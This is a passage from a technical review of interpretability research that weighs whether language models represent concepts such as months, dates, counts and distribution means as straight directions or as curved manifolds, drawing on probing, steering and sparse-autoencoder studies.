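so the seven items lie on a circle. The associations determine only the size of each circle. If C₀ to C₃ are 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the eigenvalues are 1.35 for k = 1, 0.54 for k = 2 and 0.30 for k = 3. After one subtracts the average vector, the k = 1 plane contains 62% of the variance. A plot of the two leading dimensions then shows the seven items evenly spaced and in order, although the calculation used nothing but associations between seven separate items.

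The other 38% lies in the remaining two planes. In three-dimensional plots, the months form a saddle rather than a flat circle, and Karkada and colleagues attribute this to the next Fourier mode.

The order around the circle also depends on the associations. If C₁, C₂ and C₃ are equal, the three eigenvalues are also equal, so no plane is dominant. If they are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, items two steps apart have the strongest association. The leading pair is then k = 3, which places those items next to each other on the circle.

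*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry and tested it on the chords in 371 Bach chorales. The chord embeddings form the circle of fifths, in which the roots of neighbouring chords are seven semitones apart instead of one. The average cosine between the predicted and actual positions was 0.98.

Word statistics in real text are only roughly symmetric. In a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words, Storan and colleagues found that the number of steps between two months explained 87% of the variation in their association. The predicted positions matched the embeddings with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the month labels. Successive months were typically 31° apart in the leading plane, close to the 30° expected if the months were evenly spaced around a circle.

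The theory also predicts a curve for quantities that don't form a cycle. For example, the association between two historical years falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. Karkada and colleagues show that years should therefore form an open curve with smaller ripples in additional dimensions, and they found this shape in word embeddings. The curve has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years. Modell and colleagues argued that a network might bend a feature so that later layers can read more functions of it. But no later layer reads a word embedding's vectors during training, so the statistics of the text are enough to bend the curve.

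The training objective determines whether a wider network still arranges the months in a circle. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct each month separately, so it makes the months perpendicular once it has enough dimensions. A word embedding is trained to match the associations between words, and perpendicular vectors would be wrong for months that often appear together, so it keeps the circle at any width.

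### A hidden season

The circle of months doesn't even require the months to appear together. Karkada and colleagues changed the statistics of English Wikipedia so that every pair of months had an association of zero, and left all other pairs as they were. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, still arranged the months in a circle in the correct order. (They left "May" out when choosing the plane, because it is also a verb.)

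The missing information had come from other words whose use varies with the season. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" appears more often with "August". Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

Karkada and colleagues propose a model in which the time of year is a hidden variable that raises or lowers the probability of many words at once. The association between two words depends on how far apart their seasons are, and the eigenvalues of this seasonal pattern grow with the number of seasonal words. Removing the associations between months alters only 144 of the 625 million entries in the word-association matrix, too few to disturb the pattern. An embedding with a dimension for every word would reproduce the altered entries, but one with 1,000 dimensions keeps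 mainly the patterns that many words share.

The ground truth is harder to state here. Although each word is a separate item in the text, a hidden angle explains the words' statistics more simply than a long list of pairwise correlations. The network may therefore arrange the words in a circle because it has recovered a real variable. But training a word embedding never requires the network to add or compare dates, so the circle doesn't show that anything uses the angle.

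### Circles that a network calculates with

Networks that learn modular addition do use the angle. In this task, numbers wrap around at a limit p, as they do on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. If each hour is an angle, 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Their sum is 420°, which is the same angle as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and co-authors found that a small transformer had learned to add this way. Let the number a have the angle θₐ = 2πka/p for some whole number k. The network represents the cosine and sine of this angle, and of the angle for b, and combines them by the standard formulas:

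cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b
sin(θₐ + θ_b) = sin θₐ cos θ_b + cos θₐ sin θ_b

The nonlinear parts of the network approximate the products. It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c) = cos(θₐ + θ_b) cos θ_c + sin(θₐ + θ_b) sin θ_c,

which is a linear function of the two sums above. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. If p = 113, the closest wrong answer still scores 0.9985, so a single circle leaves little margin. Networks use several values of k. Each has different closest wrong answers, so adding the scores separates the correct answer from the rest.

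Prieto and colleagues trained a network on addition with p = 113, on data with no correlations that could produce a circle. To test what the network used, they kept only the cosine and sine directions of the most important frequencies and replaced the rest of each number's vector with its average. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94%. When they removed only those directions instead, it fell to 3%. The network also gave correct answers for pairs it had not seen in training, so it had learned more than a list of answers.

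A task without a cycle produced a flat arrangement instead. The same researchers trained a network to predict the compass direction from one of the 1,000 largest US cities to another. Linear probes fitted to some of the cities predicted the map coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. The whole network was 98% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 93% when the researchers kept only the two coordinate directions, and to 22% when they removed those two.

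Both networks store values such as a cosine or a longitude along straight directions. Prieto and colleagues still see the cosine as a possible exception to the linear representation hypothesis. Doubling the strength of a feature like "is in French" gives more of that feature, but doubling a cosine of 0.6 gives 1.2, which is not the cosine of any angle.

### A straight code that looked nonlinear

OthelloGPT is a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. It reads only a list of moves, so it has to keep track of the board to know which moves are legal. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) tested whether probes could recover the board from the model's activations. According to a reassessment, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), the probes were 64 small nonlinear networks, one for each square. They classified each square as black, white or empty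 with high accuracy, while linear probes did poorly.

This representation seemed nonlinear until *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that OthelloGPT represents each disc relative to the player whose turn it is, as "mine" or "yours". Lee and colleagues report that linear probes reached 62–75% accuracy when classifying discs as black or white, and 99% when classifying them as "mine" or "yours". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) separately obtained 90.8% in the first layer and up to 99.5% in later ones.

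If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and the turn is +1 when Black moves and −1 when White does, then a disc's colour is ownership × turn, with +1 for black. A direction for "mine" therefore stands for black on half of the turns and for white on the other half. A linear probe can add ownership and turn but cannot multiply them, while a nonlinear probe can learn the product. The linear probes therefore failed because of the feature the researchers chose to probe for.

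Adding vectors for "mine" or "yours" to the activations also changed the moves that the network predicted, so it uses these directions. This supports the linear hypothesis for the state of the board, but it only weakly tests the manifold hypothesis, because a square is mine, yours or empty, with no intermediate values that a curve could represent.

### Onion codes

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a representation that fits neither hypothesis. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read one token at a time and update a single vector called the state. The GRUs had to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order, so the state after reading had to contain the whole sequence.

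A linear code would give each position its own subspace. The smallest networks instead used almost the same direction for a token wherever it appeared, and marked its position by size. Suppose token a has the direction (1, 0), token b has (0, 1), and the three positions have scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence a, b, a then gives the state

1 · (1, 0) + 0.1 · (0, 1) + 0.01 · (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1).

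The first entry of (1.01, 0.1) is larger, so the first token is a. After outputting it, the network subtracts (1, 0), which leaves (0.01, 0.1), so the next token is b. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), so the last token is a. The researchers call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

They tested each possible code by changing one or more tokens in the final state and checking whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. The table gives the share of altered sequences it repeated correctly:

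| Assumed code | 48 dimensions | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbouring positions | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The small networks had little room for a linear code, which would need nearly 300 directions, one for each combination of token and position, with up to nine active at once in 48 or 64 dimensions. An onion needs only 30 directions. The onion works because the network always has to produce the tokens in the same order and receives each token it produces as its next input. Networks of the same size without this feedback learned linear codes.

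In Garg and colleagues' terms, the onion representation is close to linear storage without linear accessibility. Each combination of token and position adds a roughly fixed vector to the state, but the vectors for one token in different positions are nearly parallel, so no linear probe can separate them. In the networks with 64 dimensions, an ordinary nonlinear probe reading the whole sequence at once also failed, but probes that removed one token at a time succeeded. The vectors for a token don't form a curve either, because position changes only their length. Evidence against linear features is therefore not necessarily evidence for manifolds.

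Onion interventions also worked in the largest networks (bottom row of the table), even though these have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that learned scales, one for each entry of the state, can imitate separate subspaces closely enough. A successful intervention thus shows that a description is good enough to control the network, but another description may work equally well.

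They acknowledge that nobody has found onion codes in larger networks or in transformers. They argue that language models also have to fit many features into relatively few dimensions, so similar codes could form in them.

### From a circle to the code behind it

The month circle in a word embedding and the number circles in an addition network consist of the same cosines and sines, so their shape alone isn't enough to identify their cause. Storan and colleagues attribute the month circle to symmetry in the text and the number circles to the addition task itself.

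Prieto and colleagues conclude that circles do not necessarily count against the linear hypothesis, because correlated one-dimensional features can be enough to explain them.

But a network could still use a circle that comes from word statistics. Language models also learn from text in which months appear together, and Karkada and colleagues raise the possibility that later layers use the resulting angles to work out which month is five months after November. Showing that co-occurrence predicts the circle therefore doesn't rule out a circular feature. Evidence for one would have to come from the network's calculations. If the network adds months by angle, turning the activation for any month by 30° should move the answer forward by one month.

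## What do measurements and interventions on language models show?

Engels and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They gave the models questions such as "Four months from January is", moved the activation for "January" to another month's position on a circle, and recorded how the answer changed. To search for such circles, they first needed a criterion for whether a two-dimensional pattern is one feature or two.

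### Features that don't split

In their definition, a feature assigns a point f, with one or more coordinates, to every input on which it is active. A multi-dimensional feature is reducible if one can rotate and shift the axes so that the coordinates fall into two groups, a and b, that meet one of these conditions:

- The feature is separable: p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b). Knowing a gives no information about b.
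- The feature is a mixture: p(a, b) = w · p(a) · δ(b) + (1 − w) · q(a, b). In a share w of cases, b is zero and only a varies. The remaining cases, described by q, never overlap with these.

A feature that meets neither condition under any rotation is irreducible. Real activations never meet the conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues compute two scores:

S(f) = the minimum of I(a; b) over all rotations

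M(f) = the maximum, over v and c, of P( |v·f + c| < 0.1 · √E[(v·f + c)²] )

I(a; b) is the mutual information, the number of bits that one group of coordinates gives about the other. M is the largest share of points that lie within a single thin, straight band. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

The result depends on how many values the feature has. Suppose the four seasons are equally common and evenly spaced around a circle. Rotating the axes can put them at (±0.71, ±0.71). Each coordinate then takes two values, independently of the other, so S is zero and the circle of seasons counts as two yes-or-no features. Seven days cannot form such a grid, so the weekday circle is not separable. This difference comes from the number of points and has little to do with whether a network uses the values as positions on a curve.

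Engels and colleagues looked for candidate multidimensional features by grouping the latents of sparse autoencoders according to the cosines between their directions. They reconstructed each activation from one group alone and gave two scores to two-dimensional projections of the resulting points. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the ones for days, months and years of the 20th century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on one combination of the scores, and 8th, 105th and 12th on another. Using the same method, they also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

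For the weekdays in GPT-2, S was 0.95 bits and M was 0.475. Nearly half of the points therefore lay in one thin band, compared with 29% for a perfect heptagon with equally common days. The difference could arise because real points vary in their distance from the centre and some days are more common than others. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components (the directions in which the points vary second and third most). The first component measured overall strength, so the whole shape was closer to a cone. The multidimensional linear formula predicts a cone if the day determines the angle while the strength of the feature varies.

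### Calendar arithmetic

Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 125 and 31 correctly. GPT-2 has the same kinds of circles in its activations but got 10 and 8 right, about as many as guessing would give, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

The intervention on the two larger models had three steps:

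1. Reduce the activations for the day or month to five principal components, and fit a linear probe that predicts the cosine and sine of its angle.
2. Replace the coordinates in the probe's plane with those of another day or month.
3. Set everything outside the plane to its average over all the questions, so that no second copy of the original day can influence the answer.

In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, especially for weekdays. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the old answer's logit was on average 2.58 lower than the new answer's (logits are the scores from which a model computes probabilities), which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the new answer. With the plane the autoencoder found, it was 2.01 lower, or odds of about 7 to 1. When the researchers applied the layer-8 probe at layer 6, it had no effect, but the autoencoder's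 plane still gave a difference of 2.32 in favour of the new answer. They take this as a hint that the autoencoder found a more robust version of the feature.

These results are good evidence that the days share a plane. If the seven days were represented by perpendicular vectors of equal length, any one plane would contain only a third of the variation between them, and changing the activation within that plane would probably have had a much smaller effect. But each intervention moved the activation from one known day or month to another in a single step, without following a straight or curved path between them.

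The grid of positions described earlier, where the predicted day depended mainly on the angle, includes straight paths. Along a straight line from Tuesday to Friday, the angle passes through Wednesday and Thursday in order, so a straight path in this plane should work about as well as an arc, even between distant days. But Wurgaft and colleagues saw straight paths jump between non-adjacent days. The results may differ because Engels and colleagues held everything outside the plane at its average, while a straight path through the full space also changes other dimensions. Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral 7B's representations of days and months in three dimensions and found that both loops bend through the third, which a flat plot hides.

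### Cosine similarity and distance along a curve

Modell and colleagues wanted to know what distances between activations mean. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance d between them, such as the number of days between two dates. They then make two assumptions. One is continuous correspondence, the one-to-one match between values and unit vectors described earlier. The other is that, for nearby values z and z′, the cosine similarity between their vectors depends only on the distance between the values:

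cos(v(z), v(z′)) = g(d(z, z′)²), where g decreases from g(0) = 1.

Their main theorem follows from adding up small steps. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2cos. For a small step, g(d²) is approximately 1 + g′(0)d², so the straight-line distance between the vectors is approximately

√(−2g′(0)) · d.

The factor in front of d is the same everywhere on the manifold, so the length of a path along the manifold is this factor times the length of the corresponding path through the feature's values. On a circle where d is the angle, cos d ≈ 1 − d²/2, so g′(0) is −1/2 and the factor is 1.

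The cosine similarity between the vectors for two distant values can be almost anything under this theory, because the assumption covers only nearby values. For example, a curve could bend back so that the vectors for 1900 and 1990 are close together, and the distance along the curve would still reflect the 90 years between them.

Modell and colleagues checked the theory on three sets of vectors. Colours and calendar dates came from text-embedding-large-3, an OpenAI model that converts a whole text into one vector of 3,072 numbers. Years came from the group of latents that Engels and colleagues had found in GPT-2. Modell and colleagues estimated distance along the manifold by linking every point to its nearest neighbours and adding up the lengths of the links on the shortest route between two points. For dates, this distance had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them.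 The evidence for colours was weaker.

For years, the order was almost perfect, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the distances did not match the number of years because recent years were too far apart. The researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year), because OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is about six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

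The researchers chose the logarithmic scale after the first scale had failed, so its good fit only weakly supports the theory. Any open curve that doesn't cross itself fits some scale perfectly, since one can define the distance between two years as the length of the curve between them. However, the logarithmic scale can be tested on other models, because it implies that the stretched part of the curve should move towards more recent years in a model with a later cutoff.

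To prepare the data for the checks, Modell and colleagues removed pale and very bright colours, names such as those of fruits and gemstones, and some outliers. They also reduced the OpenAI vectors to a few dimensions, though they acknowledge that the discarded dimensions often contained clear structure too. They made no interventions, so their results don't show whether a model uses these distances. The results also don't require a curve between neighbouring values, because the estimated routes are made only of straight links.

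### Scoring rival shapes

In these studies, the researchers usually looked at a plot and recognized a circle or a curve. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, instead score several shapes on the same activations. Each candidate shape is a rule for how far apart two values should be. For dates, let y run from 0 at the start of the year to 1 at the end, and let δ be the difference between two dates:

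| Shape | Distance rule | Start to middle of the year | Start to end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Circle | 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)) | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Clusters | 1 for any two different values | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The method looks for a matrix W that projects the activations to a few dimensions, usually three, so that the distances between the projected points follow the rule. It minimizes

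Σ ( ‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)² )²

over all pairs of examples. The score, called stress, comes from examples that the method did not use to fit W:

S = Σ ( ‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ )² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

A stress of zero means a perfect fit, and the shape with the lowest stress wins.

Tiblias and colleagues applied this to short questions about time. A typical prompt describes three people who each took a bus on a different date, then asks who was first. Dates generally formed a circle, while durations and frequencies formed a line on a logarithmic scale, on which a day and a week are about as far apart as a week and two months. Tiblias and colleagues caution that the logarithmic pattern may have arisen because they spaced the durations and frequencies that way themselves. The shapes were mostly the same across models from three families.

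The shape also depended on the question, so a model may not have one fixed shape for a concept. After the same description of three birthdays, activations at the end of the prompt formed a circle when the question was about who was oldest, and separate clusters when it was about who was born in a particular season.

The best-fitting shapes often led by narrow margins. Tiblias and colleagues resampled their results 500 times to separate the leading shapes, and suggest that a model may hold several valid shapes at once. In another test, on cities, a sphere fitted better than flat and other curved alternatives. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the sphere scored 2.29 on −log S, and the next best shape scored 2.12.

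W can create a circle out of straight features, so a low stress for the circle does not establish that the activations themselves form one. Suppose the twelve months have perpendicular directions. A matrix that sends the direction of month k to (cos 30°k, sin 30°k) projects them onto a circle in calendar order, and it will do the same for new sentences. The cluster rule is at a severe disadvantage in three dimensions, where at most four points can be equally far apart, although Tiblias and colleagues report similar results with more dimensions.

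Their controls with randomized labels gave high stress, so the method does not fit just any shape to any data. A more relevant control would move each month to a random new position on the circle and keep that position the same in every sentence. This would distinguish months that lie on a circle from months represented as twelve perpendicular directions, because only the perpendicular directions would still fit perfectly.

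To test whether models use these representations, the researchers added random noise to the activation of the date in the first layer. Noise in the subspace they had found reduced accuracy, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. The same noise in a random subspace had no detectable effect unless the subspace had about a hundred dimensions or more. This shows where the models store information about dates, but not that the curve matters. Noise in a plane moves a point along a circle as well as off it, and noise along a straight feature would also make its value harder to read. The researchers did not test paths between neighbouring dates.

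### Counting characters

To predict where a text with lines of fixed width will break, a language model needs the number of characters in the current line. Goodfire cites *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a 2025 paper by Wes Gurnee and co-authors, as evidence that this count lies on a smooth curve, although a single direction would seem to suit a quantity that simply grows.

A straight feature must cover a long range to distinguish many values. If neighbouring counts are one unit apart on a line, the counts 1 and 100 are 99 units apart, so the count would dominate some activations. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart while all its points stay about equally far from the centre.

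No steering experiment could realistically distinguish a straight path from a curved one between neighbouring counts. With 100 counts evenly spaced around a circle, the midpoint of the straight line between two neighbours is 0.9995 of the radius from the centre. The two hypotheses make noticeably different predictions only for steps of many characters, where a straight feature requires one direction to work across the whole range.

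### The mean of a distribution

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution whose mean they set. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with a standard deviation of 100, the activations formed a smooth curve. Plots of several other models' activations showed similar curves.

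*The Shape of Beliefs* reports that linear probes identified the correct mean at every layer, with accuracy between 0.87 and 0.99. But a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the curve. The researchers conclude that no single direction represents the mean over the whole range.

A probe may fail this test even if the linear hypothesis is true. If the model does represent the mean along one direction, a probe trained on 300 and 350 will place its threshold near 325 and put both 500 and 550 in the upper class. Its accuracy on that pair will be 50%, or chance, even though it gives 550 a higher value than 500. The paper doesn't mention adjusting the threshold for each pair. A fairer test would check whether the probe still ranks the larger mean higher. The plotted activations are better evidence against a single direction because they curve, while points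 along one direction would lie on a straight line.

Curved steering worked better than straight steering over a long distance, from a mean of 300 to one of 700. Halfway along the straight line, the predicted mean was about 500, but the spread of the predictions was much too large. The researchers did not compare the two methods between nearby means, such as 300 and 350, where a straight path might have done as well.

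The task itself doesn't require a curve. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the ideal logit of the number x is

−(x − μ)²/(2σ²) = (μ/σ²) · x − x²/(2σ²) − μ²/(2σ²).

The last term is the same for every x, so it does not affect the probabilities. If σ is fixed, the rest changes linearly with μ. At the last layer, logits are linear in the activation, apart from a normalization step, so a single direction could represent the mean exactly. Averaging the ideal logits for means of 300 and 700 gives the ideal logits for a mean of 500, with the same spread. The spread in the experiment probably grew because the model's predictions are not exactly normal far from the mean, or because of the normalization. The curve therefore shows how this model represents the mean, and other models could represent it differently.

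The same formula may explain why the researchers failed to predict activations for pairs of mean and standard deviation by adding the shift for the mean to the shift for the standard deviation. This failure counts against treating the two as separate features that add up, whether those features are straight or curved. Raising the mean by 100 changes μ/σ² by 0.01 if σ is 100 and by 0.04 if σ is 50, so one should not expect the shifts to add up. The quantities μ/σ² and 1/σ² would be more natural candidates for separate features.

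### Steering between averages

Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19 to show that the curved shapes in its activations affect its output. They divided each quantity's range into 5 to 10 equal parts, computed the average activation for each part, and moved the activation from one average to the next. For temperature, they used the sentence "Today it's 75 degrees Fahrenheit outside, which is", with different numbers, and tracked the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning", which changed smoothly and in a sensible order. Ages, years, colours and days gave similar results.

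The path consisted of straight lines between neighbouring averages, although the researchers describe the experiment as steering along the manifold and as evidence for structure beyond the linear hypothesis. These straight paths worked, which answers the question about neighbouring points. On a circle divided into 5 to 10 equal parts, the midpoint of each line is between 0.81 and 0.95 of the radius from the centre, so the model evidently tolerates small departures from a curve.

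They report no comparison with a curved path, or with one straight line from the lowest value to the highest. For temperature, the straight-line comparison matters most, because if a line from the coldest average to the hottest produced the same sequence of words, one direction would be enough to control the answer. Bhalla and colleagues list the geometry of temperature, age, formality and sentence length as a line, although they may mean any open curve. The results for days and colours cannot come from a single direction, because the path returns to its start, but they could come from several directions in one subspace.

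### Evidence for single directions

Researchers have found linear representations of many concepts, and those who study manifolds generally accept this. Engels and colleagues find the evidence for one-dimensional features convincing, citing linear representations of whether a statement is true, longitude and latitude, and people's years of birth and death. Goodfire calls linear models "surprisingly powerful".

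The most common way to steer a model is to move its activations along one direction. To steer truthfulness, for example, one subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for similar true ones, then adds some multiple of the difference to new activations. According to Goodfire, this works robustly if the concept is linear. Changes along a direction can also shift some graded quantities. Tiblias and colleagues describe 2024 work by Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui showing that raising or lowering certain activations can make a model answer with a higher or lower number, such as a person's year of birth.

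This and the common directions that Park and colleagues found for gender, translation and capitals support the weak version of the linear hypothesis. Sparse autoencoders also produce many latents with recognizable meanings, such as Arabic text or the Eiffel Tower. Bhalla and colleagues mention practical uses, including debugging deployed networks and identifying possible biomarkers. However, given the earlier results with nearly random directions, a recognizable latent is only modest evidence that the model uses its direction.

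Many of these successes would also be possible on a manifold. A concept such as truth has only two values, and two points always lie on a straight line, so it cannot reveal a curve. A linear probe can be very accurate on a curved shape even for a graded quantity. If cities lie on a sphere, their height above the plane of the equator is proportional to the sine of their latitude. For latitudes spread evenly between 60° south and 60° north, the sine has a correlation of 0.999 with the latitude, so a probe that uses only this height would look almost perfect. The flat maps that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark extracted from language models in 2023 are therefore compatible with the sphere that Tiblias and colleagues prefer.

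An intervention that works across a wide range of values is stronger evidence for a straight feature. If adding the same vector raises the predicted year of birth by the same amount for people born in 1800 and in 1980, the feature is unlikely to curve much.

### How common are manifolds?

Bhalla and colleagues say that manifolds are ubiquitous in language models. Their direct evidence covers nine concepts: colour, temperature, age, geography, day, year, formality, sentence length and political bias. They chose these because the values vary continuously or have an obvious structure. For most of them, they used a single sentence template and changed only the value, so the main differences between activations were bound to reflect that value. This is a good way to study the shape of a concept, but it cannot show what share of a model's features are curved.

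The search by Engels and colleagues is closer to a survey, because they did not choose the concepts in advance. Among the 1,000 groups of latents in GPT-2, they highlight only the three calendar features as clear circles. They give four possible reasons for not finding more: people may be unable to interpret some of the high-scoring groups, most manifolds may have more than two dimensions, the grouping method may be too weak, or there may not be many to find. Bhalla and colleagues argue for the third reason, since latents on the same manifold need not point in similar directions. They grouped latents by firing patterns and found a few curves without labels, but did not report how many groups were something else.

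Goodfire has also shown a curve found by an automated search, but has not yet published the details of the search. The curve orders words by how closely they rhyme with "-ore", with "door" at one end, "car" further along and "wire" at the other end. A sparse autoencoder splits the curve into 23 latents, with labels such as words beginning with "Hor", words beginning with "Mor", and legal party names such as "Petitioner". The curve is a simpler description than the list of latents, but Goodfire reports no intervention on it, and the model could have separate features for word beginnings such as "Hor" and "Mor".

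Some curves may have no function. Engels and colleagues describe earlier work by Michael Hanna and co-authors, who found that the numbers from 0 to 100 formed a U-shape in GPT-2 on one type of prompt, but that the shape had no causal role in the model's answers. Counting curved plots would therefore overstate how many curved features a model uses.

The search for straight features has the opposite bias, because researchers have trained autoencoders with millions of latents, and every latent is a direction by construction. The difference between millions of latents and a few dozen known manifolds therefore reflects the tools more than the models. Counting features would also give a rare name the same weight as the days of the week. A model could have very few curved features and still use them often, since dates, times and numbers appear in so much text.

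The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models:

| Study | Language models | Quantities | Change to the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | days, months, years | replacement by other points in a plane |
| Modell and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B, an OpenAI embedding model | colours, dates, years, days, months | none |
| Tiblias and colleagues | Llama, Qwen and Gemma models from 2 to 70 billion parameters | dates, times, durations, frequencies, events, cities | random noise |
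| *The Shape of Beliefs* | mainly Llama 3.2 1B | mean and standard deviation | a straight line and a curve over a long distance |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | nine concepts, five of them with steering | straight lines between neighbouring averages |

Apart from the OpenAI model, these are open models, and most have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The only much larger one is the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which Tiblias and colleagues ran in a compressed form. Its shapes were broadly the same as those in the smaller versions, which is some evidence that they persist with scale. But Tiblias and colleagues added noise only to the 3-billion-parameter version, so their interventions don't show whether the larger model uses its circles the same way. A larger model with more dimensions could also separate values that a smaller one has to place close together, as happened with the months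 in Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder when they gave it more room.

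## How could generated models be compared fairly with a language model?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proposed training sparse autoencoders on generated models built under different hypotheses, to see which one resembles a language model. No published study appears to have done this with generators that differ only in the shape of their features. The existing linear and manifold generators differ in many ways besides curvature, so it would be hard to tell whether curvature explained a match with either one. A fair comparison needs a precise claim, closely matched generators, and criteria set in advance for which results would count as evidence.

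### Making the claim precise

Lee and colleagues argue that "Is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question. Defenders of the weak version can respond to a counterexample, such as the circle of weekdays, by saying that the hypothesis covers only "some" features and that this isn't one of them. Evidence from one model also doesn't automatically apply to another.

They therefore propose stating the model, the layer, the feature and the set of inputs, along with a way of measuring errors and the largest acceptable error ε. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix W and offset b satisfy

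average error between Wx + b and y ≤ ε,

where x is the activation and y is the feature's true value for that input. This covers only whether the representation has formed. Whether the model uses it is a separate claim, which requires an intervention that changes the output in the way a change in the feature would.

Claims in this form can be false, but they don't fully separate straight features from curved ones. If the seven days of the week lie on a circle, a linear read-out gives the cosine and sine of the day's angle exactly. But if y is the day's number, from 0 to 6, the best linear read-out explains only 66% of the variance. The same circle can therefore pass or fail depending on how the researcher codes the day.

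Lee and colleagues also discuss statistical tests of the linear hypothesis. Such a test might reject the hypothesis that embeddings are normally distributed, but this is weak evidence that features are directions, because curved features could lead to the same rejection. Comparing two hypotheses that each propose a structure for features is more informative than testing one against a normal distribution.

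### Matching the generators

Both generators can have the same number of dimensions as the chosen layer and share the same groups of features, with the same frequencies, correlations and hierarchies. The linear generator represents every group with directions, while the manifold generator represents some of the groups, say 5%, as curves. It represents the rest with directions, which the manifold hypothesis allows.

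Each curve needs a straight counterpart. For a circle of radius r with all angles equally likely, the counterpart could be four directions, u, −u, v and −v, with exactly one active at a time at strength r. Both versions have one active feature, a contribution of length r, a mean of zero, and a mean squared coordinate of r²/2 along every direction in the plane. Their dimension, L0, length and covariance therefore match exactly. The four directions together fire as often as the circle, but each one fires only a quarter as often.

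The two versions differ only in higher-order statistics. The average fourth power of the coordinate along u is r⁴/2 for the four directions and 3r⁴/8 for the circle. With seven evenly spaced directions, all averages up to the sixth power match the circle's. Matching ever more statistics would eventually remove the difference the researcher wants to detect, so some must stay unmatched.

The linear generator should also have a version with two features in the plane whose strengths vary independently. A test that distinguishes a circle from only one of the linear versions might be detecting whether the features are mutually exclusive or independent, rather than curvature.

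The researcher then has to match both generators to the language model. If C is the covariance of the generated activations and C* that of the model's, multiplying every generated activation by

A = (C*)^(1/2) C^(−1/2)

gives exactly the covariance C*, provided C is invertible. This keeps straight features straight and turns circles into ellipses, so it doesn't change which hypothesis a generator represents. It also matches the average squared distance from the mean. The researcher can adjust the strengths of the features to match the spread of lengths.

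Nobody knows the L0 or the firing rates of a language model's own features, so the researcher has to try different values in each generator. The aim is to find values that make the autoencoder's latents fire about as often as the latents of an autoencoder trained on the language model. Both generators should get the same number of tries. The autoencoders for the two generators and the language model also need the same design, number of latents, sparsity and amount of training data.

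### A circle made of 32 directions

*Manifold-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a public research plan for extending Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, proposes such a comparison. It reports no experiments, and its manifold generator would not have tested the manifold hypothesis.

The plan represents a circle as 32 separate directions in the dictionary. When the feature is active, the program picks one of the 32 and gives it a strength, so no activation lies between two neighbouring directions. This is a linear model with mutually exclusive directions, like those for a set of dog breeds, except that these directions share a plane.

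An optional setting also activates the two neighbours at 0.3 times the strength. But if the directions are evenly spaced, the neighbours lie 11.25° to either side and their sideways parts cancel, so the result points in the original direction and is 1 + 0.6 × cos 11.25° ≈ 1.59 times as long. The cancellation would not be perfect, because under the plan the program shifts the angles slightly at random when it builds the dictionary. To produce a real circle, the program would have to draw a new angle from the whole range for every sample. The 32 directions would still be useful as a linear control.

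The two generators in the plan also differ in that only the linear one has a hierarchy. Manifold features have average strengths of 15 to 25, compared with 4 to 5 for features in the original benchmark, so training would strongly push an autoencoder to learn them first.

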